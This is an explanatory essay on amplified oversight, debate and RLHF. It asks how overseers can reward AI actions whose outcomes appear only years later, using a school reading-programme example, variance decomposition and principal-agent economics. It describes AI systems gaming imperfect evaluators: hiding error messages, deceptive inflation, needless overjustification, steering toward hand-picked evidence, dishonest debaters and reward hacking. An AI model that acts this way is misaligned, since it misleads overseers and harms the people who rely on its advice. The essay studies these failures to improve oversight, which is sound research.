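# Judging AI actions by forecast: the limits of amplified oversight when outcomes take years to appear

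## What is an amplified overseer, and when does it judge?

Amplified oversight, which many researchers call scalable oversight, is a family of methods for training AI systems in which the people who judge a system's behaviour get help from other AI systems. Developers train an AI largely by rewarding what an overseer approves of, where the overseer is either a person or people with AI help. Overseers need that help because AI systems now produce work that a person cannot check alone.

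A common form of this training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model gives two answers to the same request, and an evaluator picks the one that seems better. Developers use thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers evaluators will prefer. The original model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use an AI instead of a human as the evaluator. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human labels are expensive and that machine labels can be brittle or open to exploitation. The procedure doesn't check whether the evaluator was right, so if evaluators reliably overrate some kind of answer, the model learns to give that kind.

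How much this matters depends on the task. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, then at OpenAI, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A short program can score a game of Go, and a person can say whether a car is driving well. But a single person can't set economic policy or defend a large computer network, or take in enough of what is going on to judge somebody else's attempt. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale".

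Suppose a school district asks an AI which of two reading programmes to buy. One uses short drills and raises this year's test scores. The other has pupils read whole books, which does less for test scores but may do more for their adult lives, such as the jobs they get and whether they still read at forty. The AI recommends the book programme. If this happens during training, somebody has to decide how much to reward the recommendation. A school official with only an afternoon to spend would struggle to do this, because the research literature is long, the budget is complicated, and the AI may have left something out.

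### Splitting the question

Christiano and colleagues proposed to help that official with copies of the very AI in training. They called the method iterated amplification. Write H for the human, X for the AI, and Amplifyᴴ(X) for H working with several copies of X. Four processes run side by side:

1. H takes a question, puts a subquestion to X, reads the answer, puts another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes an answer to the whole. The system stores every move.
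2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to predict which subquestions H asks and how H combines the replies.
3. H′ stands in for H and, with copies of X, works through far more questions than a person has time for.
4. X learns to give in one go the answers that H′ and the copies reached in several steps.

At the start X answers at random, so H is in effect working alone. X first learns to answer the simple questions that H can answer unaided. With X's help on those, H can answer slightly harder ones, which X then learns too, and so on. If all goes well, the result approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of H would answer. H need not split questions efficiently, because X has something to learn as long as H with helpers does somewhat better than one copy of X.

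The mechanism is clearest in one of the paper's five test tasks, where the goal is to find where item x ends up after 32 repeats of a fixed shuffle σ of 64 items. Since σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x)), H can ask where x goes after 16 shuffles and then where that item goes after 16 more. Each of those questions splits the same way, down to a single shuffle, which H can look up. X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting procedure per task, while ordinary training took tens of millions of worked examples.

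However, a hand-written program played the part of H, so the experiments give no evidence about whether people can split messy questions well. Later results are mixed. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) trained language-model agents to hand subtasks to copies of themselves, mostly in settings where the subtasks looked like smaller versions of the original task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports an experiment where delegation helped with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks drew out what a conversation was about, but no step checked whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

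In these 2018 experiments, X imitated the answers of the human-and-AI team, an approach that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification. Christiano and colleagues expected that in many important applications, developers would instead derive a reward from the team's judgments and train X to maximise it. A team used this way is an amplified overseer. To judge the book programme, one assistant could examine the costs, another could review research on similar programmes, and a third could look for groups of pupils who might lose out. The human would then weigh their findings.

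*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a related method in which two AIs argue over a question before a human judge, each trying to win. Asked for the best holiday destination, for example, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the Bali side replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The debate ends when a debater has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge follows one line of argument instead of every possible one, and the method works if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which is the paper's hypothesis. In a small test, a program that recognised handwritten digits from six random pixels was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, it chose the honest debater's answer 88.9% of the time.

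### Getting what can be measured

Amplification was supposed to do more than catch mistakes. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a slow catastrophe that needs no malicious AI. Trial and error is a powerful way to reach any goal that people can measure over short periods. Somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work. Trial and error is less useful for helping Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick signal shows which attempts succeeded. *What failure looks like* draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and reducing crime, and between raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live good lives. Institutions already tend to pursue the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can search an enormous number of strategies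 for whatever improves the measure. Eventually, improving the measure no longer advances the goal, as when police forces lower the number of complaints by suppressing them.

The two reading programmes are an example of this. Test scores arrive in the summer, and an AI rewarded for high scores will learn to recommend drills. With enough optimisation, it may find ways to raise scores without teaching anyone to read.

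In the comments on the essay, Carl Shulman objected that such a halfway state would not last, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage. He may be right about damage that people can see, but harm from a bad reading programme might show only when the pupils are adults, and the district would see little to undo before then.

Christiano and colleagues had proposed amplification as a way to avoid this dependence on proxies. They wrote that developers who can't get the right training signal tend to use a short-term proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction in place of long-term benefit to society, and that an AI maximising the proxy may end up manipulating the users. An amplified overseer could judge the real goal by estimating what the book programme is likely to do for the pupils over their lives, and reward the AI accordingly, whether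 or not any test captures the benefit.

A goal can be hard to measure because the facts are too complicated or because they lie in the future. In his replies to Shulman, Christiano focused on facts that are too complicated. He argued that videos of the AI's results would still look fine to human raters, who would have to engage with facts beyond human comprehension to see the deep problem. More and better thinking is a sensible remedy for this kind of difficulty.

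### Evidence that does not exist yet

Much of what today's overseers fail to judge correctly is complicated. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested how well eleven AI judges could assess long computer tasks, some of which looked complete but contained a subtle failure. The judges struggled to tell these apart from real successes, and giving them tools did not consistently help, although a better judge could have found the information it needed. AI judges that run searches and execute code can uncover more of this information, but *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that each extra check adds cost and delay, which limits the use of such judges in reinforcement learning. More spending on oversight might overcome this kind of difficulty.

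No record shows how the district's pupils will be doing at thirty. The evaluation time is the moment when the overseer judges and the reward becomes fixed. An amplified overseer can use everything that anyone could know at that time. For the book programme, that may be a lot, such as trials of similar programmes and studies that followed earlier pupils into adulthood. The overseer's forecast may be far better than the official's, but it is still a forecast, because no amount of thinking can produce an observation from twenty years later.

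The most detailed example in Christiano and colleagues' paper is a comparison of two designs for a city's transit system. One could train an AI on how transit systems turn out in the long run, but each new data point would take ten years to arrive, so they split the question instead. One branch, usefulness, includes a forecast of how many people will ride, which breaks down into measuring current ridership, correcting errors in the measurements and extending the trend. Each step is easier than the original question, but extending the trend still requires an assistant to guess about the future. Christiano and colleagues treated the ten-year delay as a reason to use amplification and did not present it as a limit on what amplification can deliver. They wrote that where no outside measure of quality exists, the decomposition can define the task. X can then learn that task, but a design that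 the team approved still counts as a success in training even if its trains later run empty.

Others have stated the limit more directly, though usually while making a different point. Irving and colleagues remarked that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. They meant hidden evidence, but an event that has not happened yet is also hidden from both the debaters and the judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed in *RLHS* that the usefulness of an AI's advice lies in its consequences, not its text, so an evaluator who gives feedback straight after the conversation is predicting those consequences, and the advice can influence the prediction. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) stated the limit most plainly in *Future-as-Label*, where they wrote that an AI judge re-evaluates the same information the predictor had, whereas an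 event that has since taken place supplies new evidence.

Debate has an extra difficulty with forecasts because they involve chance. Irving and colleagues showed how two debaters could settle the result of a very long simulation. One states the result and the simulation's state at the halfway point, the other says which half contains an error, and they keep halving until the judge has a single step to check. This fails when the simulation includes random events, because a dishonest debater can choose them so that each step is plausible but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. An account of how a reading lesson at seven leads to a career at thirty-five could be manipulated in the same way, and Irving and colleagues left the problem open. They did want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can justify it, which would at least stop the AI from inventing certainty, though the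 district would still have to choose a programme to buy.

The overseer can wait for some results before it judges. The district might run both programmes for a year in different schools and let the overseer see the results before it sets the reward. This moves the evaluation time and gives the overseer real observations, but only of the first year. Any practical wait still leaves the overseer to predict later consequences, because nobody can train an AI if each reward takes decades.

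A developer can therefore choose between two kinds of reward. A forecast reward depends on how good the overseer predicts an action's consequences will be, while an outcome reward depends on the observed consequences. Suppose the overseer gives the book programme a 60% chance of serving the pupils better. The forecast reward for the AI's recommendation would be the same whether the programme later succeeded or failed, because it is set beforehand. An outcome reward would differ between the two cases.

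Developers have trained AI systems with both outcome rewards and forecast rewards. Turtel and colleagues used outcome rewards. Their model gave probabilities for news events a few days to several weeks ahead, and its score depended on what then happened. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose forecast rewards in *MONA*, a training method from Google DeepMind. Their overseer may take as long as it likes, consult prediction markets or commission a research project, but the reward must not depend on what the AI's action led to. They argue that an AI that earns reward from later results has a reason to tamper with those results.

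An outcome reward is easy to set up for the drill programme, because the test scores it is meant to raise arrive before the school year ends. The benefits claimed for the book programme can enter the AI's training only as someone's forecast.

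## Is judging before the outcome a handicap?

An overseer who has to reward the book programme today will sometimes reward a failure. How often this happens depends on how much of the programme's eventual value can be predicted from today's evidence, and probability theory can separate that part from the rest. Let a be the AI's action, here recommending the book programme to a district, and let V be the long-run value of that action. Let I be all the information that exists at evaluation time, including whatever the AI knows. The best possible forecast from this information, meaning the one with the smallest average squared error, is E[V | I, a], the average value of V given I and a.

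In an invented example, V is 1 if a programme leaves a district's pupils better off at age thirty than their present lessons would, and 0 otherwise. Half of the districts have teachers who are used to teaching whole books, and the programme's chance of success depends on the teachers.

| Teachers in the district | Book programme succeeds | Drill programme succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Used to teaching whole books | 80% | 50% |
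| Not used to it | 40% | 50% |

Across all districts, the book programme succeeds 60% of the time. An overseer who knows about a district's teachers can give that district a more accurate forecast of 80% or 40%.

The law of total variance splits the variation in V into two parts:

Var(V | a) = Var(E[V | I, a]) + E[Var(V | I, a)]

The left side measures how much results vary among the districts that receive the recommendation. The first term on the right is the variation that a forecaster can predict from the evidence, and the last term is the variation that remains among districts with the same evidence. For the book programme, the total is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The best forecast is always 0.2 above or below its average of 0.6, so the predictable part is 0.2² = 0.04. The remainder is the average of 0.8 × 0.2 and 0.4 × 0.6, which is 0.20, so even a perfect forecaster could predict only a sixth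 of the variation.

An actual overseer makes some forecast F, which may be worse than the best one. Its average squared error is

E[(V − F)²] = E[Var(V | I, a)] + E[(E[V | I, a] − F)²]

The official with one free afternoon, who forecasts 60% everywhere, has an error of 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24. An assistant who reads the staff records can reduce this to 0.20. Amplification shrinks the second term in this way, but no number of assistants can lower the error below 0.20. Only new observations, such as those from a pilot year, could do that.

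### The AI cannot see the future either

There is a strong argument that the remaining 0.20 is not a drawback of judging early, because the AI did not know how the pupils would turn out either. If it recommends books to a district with suitable teachers and the programme fails anyway, it made the right choice and had bad luck. An outcome reward of 0 would discourage a choice the AI should repeat, while a forecast reward of 0.8 would not.

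Let J stand for what the AI knew when it chose, which is part of I. By the law of iterated expectations,

E[ E[V | I, a] | J, a ] = E[V | J, a]

The left side is the average forecast reward from a perfect forecaster, and the right side is the average outcome reward for an action, given what the AI knew. Because the two are equal, the action with the higher average forecast reward also has the higher average outcome reward.

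In ten districts with suitable teachers, outcome rewards for the book programme would typically be eight 1s and two 0s, and forecast rewards would be ten 0.8s. Both average 0.8, which is higher than the 0.5 for drills. In districts without such teachers, books average 0.4 under either reward, which is lower than the average for drills. An AI trained on either reward would learn to recommend books to districts with suitable teachers and drills to those without.

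Ranking the programmes correctly takes much less data with forecasts than with outcomes. Suppose a developer compares two districts with suitable teachers, one on each programme. Books will produce the better outcome in 40% of such pairs, drills will in 10%, and the other half will tie. The developer needs about 18 districts on each programme before the true gap of 30 percentage points is twice its standard error. Where the teachers are unsuited to books, the gap is only 10 points and the developer needs almost 200. Each district would take more than twenty years to produce a result, whereas a perfect forecaster would rank the programmes correctly at once.

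Reinforcement learning already depends on this equivalence. Policy gradient methods, a standard family of training algorithms, make each action more or less likely according to its expected return. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives the formula for an agent that sees only part of its world, which uses the expected return given everything the agent has seen and done. Developers often train a second model, called a critic, to predict these returns. The predictions vary less than the returns from single runs, but the critic's errors then affect the training.

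*Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) examines the same trade-off for business decisions where part of the reward arrives late. A learner can fill in the late part with a model's prediction, which lowers the variance but adds the model's errors, or wait for the real figure, which avoids that bias but slows learning. The paper's method starts from the prediction and corrects it as real rewards arrive, so the bias falls over time while the variance rises. The reading programmes would not produce real rewards in time for such corrections.

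### What has to be true of the forecaster

So far we have assumed a perfect forecaster. A real overseer's forecast is a fair substitute for the outcome only if the overseer knows everything the AI used, the forecast is about the effect of the action, and the overseer is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 60% of the programmes they rate at 60% succeed.

A forecast can be accurate about what will happen and still be wrong about the effect of an action. Suppose pupils do well in later life in 80% of wealthy districts and 40% of poor ones, whichever programme they use, and that 90% of the districts that bought books were wealthy, compared with half of those that bought drills. Pupils then did well in 76% of the book districts and 60% of the drill districts, although the programmes made no difference. A forecaster who reports 76% and 60% is calibrated about districts that choose for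 themselves, but using those figures to reward advice would wrongly teach an AI to prefer books. Researchers who study causation write E[V | I, do(a)] for the average result if somebody made the district take action a, and forecast rewards should be based on this quantity. Outcome rewards mostly avoid the problem if the AI tries both programmes in similar districts, because those rewards depend on what followed from its own advice.

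Making sure that the overseer knows everything the AI used is harder. If, in the table's example, the AI has read the staff records but the overseer has not, the overseer forecasts 60% for books and 50% for drills in every district. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since 60% of all book programmes do succeed. But the AI gets more reward by recommending books everywhere, so it learns to ignore what it knows about the teachers. The success rate is then 60%, whereas an AI trained on outcomes would have learned to reach 65%.

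The AI can do more damage if it also influences which evidence reaches the overseer. Imagine that publishers run pilot studies and that 75% of programmes with strong pilot results go on to succeed. Of these programmes, 90% had ordinary pilots and succeed 80% of the time. The other 10% had pilots with hand-picked teachers and succeed 30% of the time. The AI can tell the two kinds apart, but the overseer can't. If publishers who hand-pick teachers get strong results almost every time, an AI searching for strong pilots will learn to go to them first, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The overseer will keep forecasting 75% for recommendations that succeed 30% of the time. The overseer was calibrated before training, but training ruined its calibration by changing which programmes it judged.

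*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result about such failures. In its model, the AI sees the full state of the world, while the evaluator sees only part of it and fills in the rest from beliefs. In one example, an AI has to install software and can hide error messages. An evaluator who sees no message has to guess whether the AI skipped the installation or tried, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, the AI learns to hide errors. In experiments with a simulated evaluator, the AI switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

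Their theorem applies when the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator is not actually the best. Compared with the best behaviour, the AI must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Deceptive inflation means gaining a higher score by making the evaluator overestimate the results more. Overjustification means giving up real value so that the evaluator underestimates the results less. An AI would do this if it recommended months of needless testing just to reassure the district. The theorem depends on the AI seeing things that the evaluator misses. Nobody can know in advance how a pupil's life will turn out by thirty, so an AI can't pick the programmes that will fail by chance and pass them off as good ones.

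Lang and colleagues also proved a version of the equal-average argument. If the evaluator knows exactly how the AI behaves in every situation and reasons perfectly about the world, the average score equals the average true value. Such an overseer would know that the AI had begun to favour hand-picked pilots and would cut the forecast from 75% to 30%. Lang and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic. Equal averages are also a weak guarantee, because such an evaluator could be right on average without observing anything, by giving all of the AI's recommendations the same score. Those scores could rank one AI against another, but they couldn't teach an AI which of its recommendations to repeat. To teach that, the average score has to equal the average true value given each fact that the AI can act on.

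Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, says the overseer's score should be an efficient estimate of true value relative to the AI. This means roughly that the AI cannot predict when the score will be too high or too low, so from the AI's point of view, maximising the score is the same as maximising the true value. Arbital describes this as difficult to achieve even when the overseer is smarter than the AI.

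An overseer can know far more than an AI and still lack a fact it needs to judge the AI's actions. Baisero and Amato studied critics that see the complete state of a simulated world while the agent sees only part of it. In one task, the agent has to leave through the right exit, which is indicated by the colour of a beacon. A critic that sees the whole map, but not what the agent has seen, can't distinguish an agent that has checked the beacon from one that hasn't, so it gives both the same value even though only the first knows where to go. Baisero and Amato proved that such values are generally biased, and their corrected method learned better policies, learned faster, or both.

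### Four gaps between forecast and outcome

These cases point to four separate reasons why an overseer's forecast can differ from what happens, and amplification helps with only some of them.

Some uncertainty, like the 0.20 in the example, can't be removed at evaluation time, even with amplification. It does little harm to training, because the AI can't act on it either. It mainly harms the districts, because some of them will buy a programme that fails, and no choice of reward would have let anyone warn them.

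Amplification was designed to supply reasoning that nobody has done yet. The overseer may already have the staff records and the trial results but not have worked out what they imply together. Assistants can work this out, but only as far as people and AI systems can split the question into parts.

The AI may also know things that the overseer doesn't. Amplification can help because the assistants can be copies of the AI, with the same knowledge. But an AI may have absorbed a pattern from millions of documents without putting it into words, and the overseer would have to ask the right question and get an honest answer. Experiments on debate often create this gap in knowledge by hiding a text from the judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information leaves the judge's ability to reason intact. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but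 Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) argues that experiments should ideally also include gaps in reasoning and other abilities, since future AI systems will probably surpass people in many ways at once. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that earlier experiments often found no benefit from debate when the judge already had all the information. Debate therefore has better experimental support as a way to pass on hidden facts than as a way to supply missing reasoning.

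Finally, nobody may have tested the overseer's calibration on questions like this one. Suppose the book programme has a 45% chance of success in some district and the drills have 50%, but the overseer gives books 60%. The AI learns to recommend books, and further forecasts from the same overseer repeat the mistake. The success rate across just eleven observed outcomes would typically be as close to the truth as this forecast, and more outcomes would bring it closer. If the overseer's errors also tend to favour goals that are easy to measure, training will pass that tendency on to the AI. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) argues that debate can remain useful on questions it can't settle, as long as the judges are well calibrated and avoid being confidently wrong in ways that a debater could exploit. More assistants can improve the arguments behind a forecast, but checking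 calibration requires comparing forecasts with real outcomes.

### Questions that computation can settle

The best-known theoretical result about debate concerns reasoning that the judge cannot finish alone. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI proposes solutions and the judge only checks them, the pair can handle the larger class NP. If two debaters play perfectly and the number of rounds can grow with the question's length, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

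The halving method for long simulations also lets a weak judge check a count of prime numbers. One debater states how many primes there are below a large number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. The other says which half is miscounted, and they repeat this on the disputed half until the judge only has to test whether a single number is prime. For a limit a hundred digits long this takes about 330 rounds, while checking every number would be infeasible. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

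Later work has strengthened the theory. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with a million logic gates, the judge needs to read about 23 bits. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, adding cross-examination expands the class of problems debate can handle from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a variant in which, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one.

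All of these theorems concern questions whose answers follow from an input that the judge can inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the answer as a function of a string of bits, so the same string always has the same answer. But today's records don't determine how a district's pupils will do. If two districts have identical records and the book programme later succeeds in one and fails in the other, any procedure that reads only the records must give the same verdict on both and be wrong about one. Moving from PSPACE to NEXP makes no difference, because the input still doesn't contain what distinguishes the two districts.

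In principle, debate could still help compute the forecast. PSPACE includes counting an enormous collection of items when a judge can check each one quickly. Suppose everyone accepts a model of how reading lessons affect later life, and the model generates a vast number of equally likely futures. Two debaters could then settle what share of those futures go well for the pupils, using the same halving method as for the primes. They would argue about all the futures together, so a dishonest debater could not win by selecting an unlikely one. Practical systems might never learn to do this, since Irving and colleagues doubted that they could learn a related method that fixes all the chance events in advance. The judge would also have to accept the model before the debate began. If the model exaggerates the benefits of reading whole books, even a flawless debate will produce a forecast with the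 same exaggeration.

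## Does forecasting bring back a bias toward what can be measured?

Forecasting partly brings back measurability bias, which means favouring goals that are easy to measure over equally valuable ones that aren't. An overseer who forecasts how pupils will do as adults gives some weight to benefits that appear in adulthood, whereas a reward based on test scores gives them none. But the weight is often too small to make the AI work on those benefits as much as it should, so an overseer can have the bias without preferring test scores at all. An overseer who raises the weight may start rewarding benefits that don't exist.

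Luck in pupils' later lives doesn't cause this bias, because the AI can't predict that luck either. Forecast errors influence the AI's choices when they favour one kind of action over another in a way the AI can learn during training.

### How a correct estimate can reward the wrong work

Suppose the AI now writes reading programmes instead of choosing between finished ones. Each programme has a short-run value, which is how much pupils' reading improves this year, and a long-run value, which is how much their adult lives improve on average. We measure both in points of equal worth. Before looking at a programme, the overseer knows only that each value has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 across programmes.

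The overseer then gets two signals. Tests in a pilot school show the short-run value with a typical error of 2 points. A review of research on similar programmes estimates the long-run value with a typical error of 20 points. If the values and errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate multiplies each signal by a weight:

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

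The short-run signal gets a weight of 100/104 = 0.96 and the long-run signal gets 100/500 = 0.20. A long-run signal of +30 counts as only +6, because a signal that high usually comes more from error than from the programme.

These weights are right for choosing among finished programmes. If programme A has a short-run signal of 10 and a long-run signal of 0, its estimated total value is 9.6. If programme B has signals of 0 and 30, its estimate is 6. An overseer who added up the raw signals would choose B and lose 3.6 points on average.

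The problem arises when the AI can change the values. Suppose each unit of effort adds one point to whichever value the AI works on, and the overseer sees the signals but not the effort. A unit spent on the short run raises the overseer's estimate by 0.96, but one spent on the long run raises it by only 0.20, because the overseer can't tell a real improvement from the usual error. The AI therefore gets almost five times as much reward for short-run work.

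If both kinds of effort do equal good, the pupils lose nothing when the AI works only on the short run. But the AI will keep doing so until a unit of long-run effort does 4.8 times as much good as a unit of short-run effort, so the pupils lose whenever long-run effort does more good but less than 4.8 times as much. They also lose if returns diminish. Suppose the benefit from each kind of effort grows with the square root of that effort, so that an even split would be best. The AI would then put 96% of its effort into the short run, and the pupils would get 16% less total benefit and 71% less long-run benefit than under an even split.

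The overseer might realise what the AI is doing and expect more short-run value from every programme. This would lower the reward for all programmes by the same amount, but an extra unit of effort would still earn 0.96 on one kind of work and 0.20 on the other. Because only the AI knows how it divided its effort, an estimate that is right on average across programmes is wrong about the effect of dividing that effort differently.

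### Seeing the effort or accepting the noise

The overseer could restore the balance by observing the effort itself. Assistants could read the programme and work out that the AI put five units of effort into the long run. The overseer would credit those five points in full and apply the weight of 0.20 only to the part of the signal that the effort doesn't explain. Another unit of effort would then earn one point on either goal.

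The overseer could also reward both raw signals at full weight. Each signal's errors average zero for any given programme, so a unit of effort again earns one point on average wherever the AI spends it. The raw signal is therefore the better incentive, even though it is a much worse estimate of a single programme's long-run value, with an average squared error of 400 compared with 80 for the weighted one. Training can average out the noise over many programmes, but this is slow. Reducing an error of 20 to 2 takes 100 independent cases. If the reviews of those cases all rely on the same few studies, they will repeat the same mistakes and averaging won't help much.

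Both approaches need some usable evidence about the long run, because without it there is nothing to reward at full weight. The overseer could still see the AI's effort, but wouldn't know how much each unit of effort improves adult lives.

A signal that the AI can inflate causes a different problem. Suppose the AI can fill a programme with features that reviewers associate with success in later life, and each unit of this work adds three points to the long-run signal without helping anyone. If the signal is given full weight, this work earns three times as much as real work on either goal. Observing the AI's effort won't help if reviewers can't tell the useless work from the useful work.

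### Workers with several tasks

Economists studied this problem in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The employer sees noisy measures of the results and pays a fixed sum plus a rate for each measure. When the tasks don't affect each other and the errors are independent, the best rate for task i is

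αᵢ = Bᵢ / (1 + r Cᵢᵢ σᵢ²)

where Bᵢ is the value of another unit of effort, r is the worker's dislike of risk, Cᵢᵢ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly to the worker, and σᵢ² is the variance of the measure's error. A noisier measure gets a lower rate, even if the task matters just as much. This looks like the overseer's weighting, but the reason is different. The employer lowers the rate because noisy pay exposes the worker to risk, for which the worker wants compensation. An AI in training needs no such compensation, although noise does slow its learning.

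The rates change when tasks compete for the worker's time. If nobody can measure how well a teacher develops higher-order thinking, the numerator in the best rate for basic skills becomes

B₁ − B₂ (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

where task 1 is basic skills and task 2 is higher-order thinking. The fraction is the amount of higher-order teaching that each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces. The employer should therefore pay less for test scores, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. If the displaced teaching is valuable enough, the best rate is zero or below.

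Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a home renovation is starker. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and without that the job is worthless. The best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, because any such bonus would draw all of the contractor's attention to speed. This result depends on the assumption that people are willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the customer asks.

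Developers can't simply copy this solution, because a fixed reward would teach the AI nothing, and its reading programmes would depend entirely on what it learned earlier. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also cautions that performance pay doesn't carry over easily to AI agents, which lack an employee's self-interest. However, the bias toward measured tasks only requires that training shifts the AI's behaviour toward whatever earns reward, not that the AI wants money.

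Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI on this basis. They assume that an AI divides limited effort as if each goal had an effective weight of

λ × (weight in the reward) + (1 − λ) × (true weight)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the reward drives the AI's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real goals, which it may already partly follow. A goal that the evaluation misses keeps only the second term. Dividing the effective weight by the true weight gives what they call a distortion index. Suppose λ is one half, both kinds of value have a true weight of 1, and the reward weights are the overseer's 0.96 and 0.20. The index is then 0.98 for the short run and 0.60 for the long run. If the overseer ignored the long run entirely, its index would be 0.50.

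Wang and Huang conclude that a measured goal gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. This can't be true of every goal, because the total effort is fixed. Whether a goal gets too little depends on how its index compares with the others. Here the short run still gets more than its share of effort, but the ratio is 1.6 instead of 4.8. The overseer's bias does less damage when the AI already tends to serve pupils' long-run interests.

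Another of Holmstrom and Milgrom's suggestions is easier to apply to AI. They found that employers should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A district could have one AI write drills and reward it based on test scores, and have a second AI write lessons on whole books and reward it based on forecasts. Test scores would no longer draw the second AI away from its work. Somebody would still have to divide the school day between the two kinds of lesson, which would require comparing a measured benefit with a forecast one.

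### Picking the highest of many estimates

Giving both signals full weight works only if the AI can't choose among programmes after seeing their signals. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimated value, that estimate tends to be too high. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its value has been overestimated.

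This effect grows with the number of options and the noise. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay that popularised the result, gives figures for options that are all worth zero. The highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average, and the highest of thirty by about two. If the AI drafts thirty equally good programmes and submits the one with the highest long-run signal, that signal will be about 41 points too high. If the AI chose by test results instead, the winner's signal would be only about 4 points too high.

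Raw signals can therefore favour the goal that is harder to measure, because the weakest evidence produces the highest numbers. A commenter on the essay illustrated this with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labelled 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest reads 60. Anyone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

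Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each estimate with prior knowledge before comparing the options. In the reading example, this means going back to the weights of 0.96 and 0.20. These weights protect the overseer from lucky errors, but they also discourage long-run work. An overseer that sees only the signals has to set a single weight on the long-run signal, so it can't solve both problems.

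The remedy also works only if the prior and the error model are right. Suppose thirty programmes vary in long-run value with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the overseer thinks the typical error in the long-run signal is 10 points when it is really 20. The overseer will give the signal a weight of 0.50 instead of 0.20. The programme with the highest signal will be worth about 9 points on average, but the overseer will estimate about 23. Results would expose a similar mistake about a short-run signal within a year or two, but this one could go uncorrected for decades.

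Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, objected to the remedy for this reason. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Demski pointed out that Bayesian estimates avoid predictable disappointment only if we assume that the prior is correct, or at least that it includes a true hypothesis. He thought calibration offered better protection, because a forecaster who has watched many high estimates fail will stop making them. That protection depends on the forecaster being able to see the failures.

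### An AI that searches for the forecaster's mistakes

Choosing among thirty drafts is a small search compared with training, in which an AI may try millions of actions and learn which kinds score well. Training also finds errors that recur, whereas an overly favourable review might come out differently if repeated. A forecaster with a mistaken view of how reading affects later life, for example, will overrate the same programmes every time.

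*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how a forecaster can pass the usual checks and still fail under this kind of search. To adapt its simplest example to reading lessons, suppose the benefit to pupils rises steadily with the share of lesson time spent on whole books, up to 99%, then falls to zero at 100% because nobody is teaching them to decode words. A forecaster studies schools with every possible share, assigned at random, and fits a straight line through zero. Its typical error across those schools is under 6% of the maximum benefit. But an AI looking for the highest forecast will choose 100%, where the forecast is almost the maximum and the true benefit is zero.

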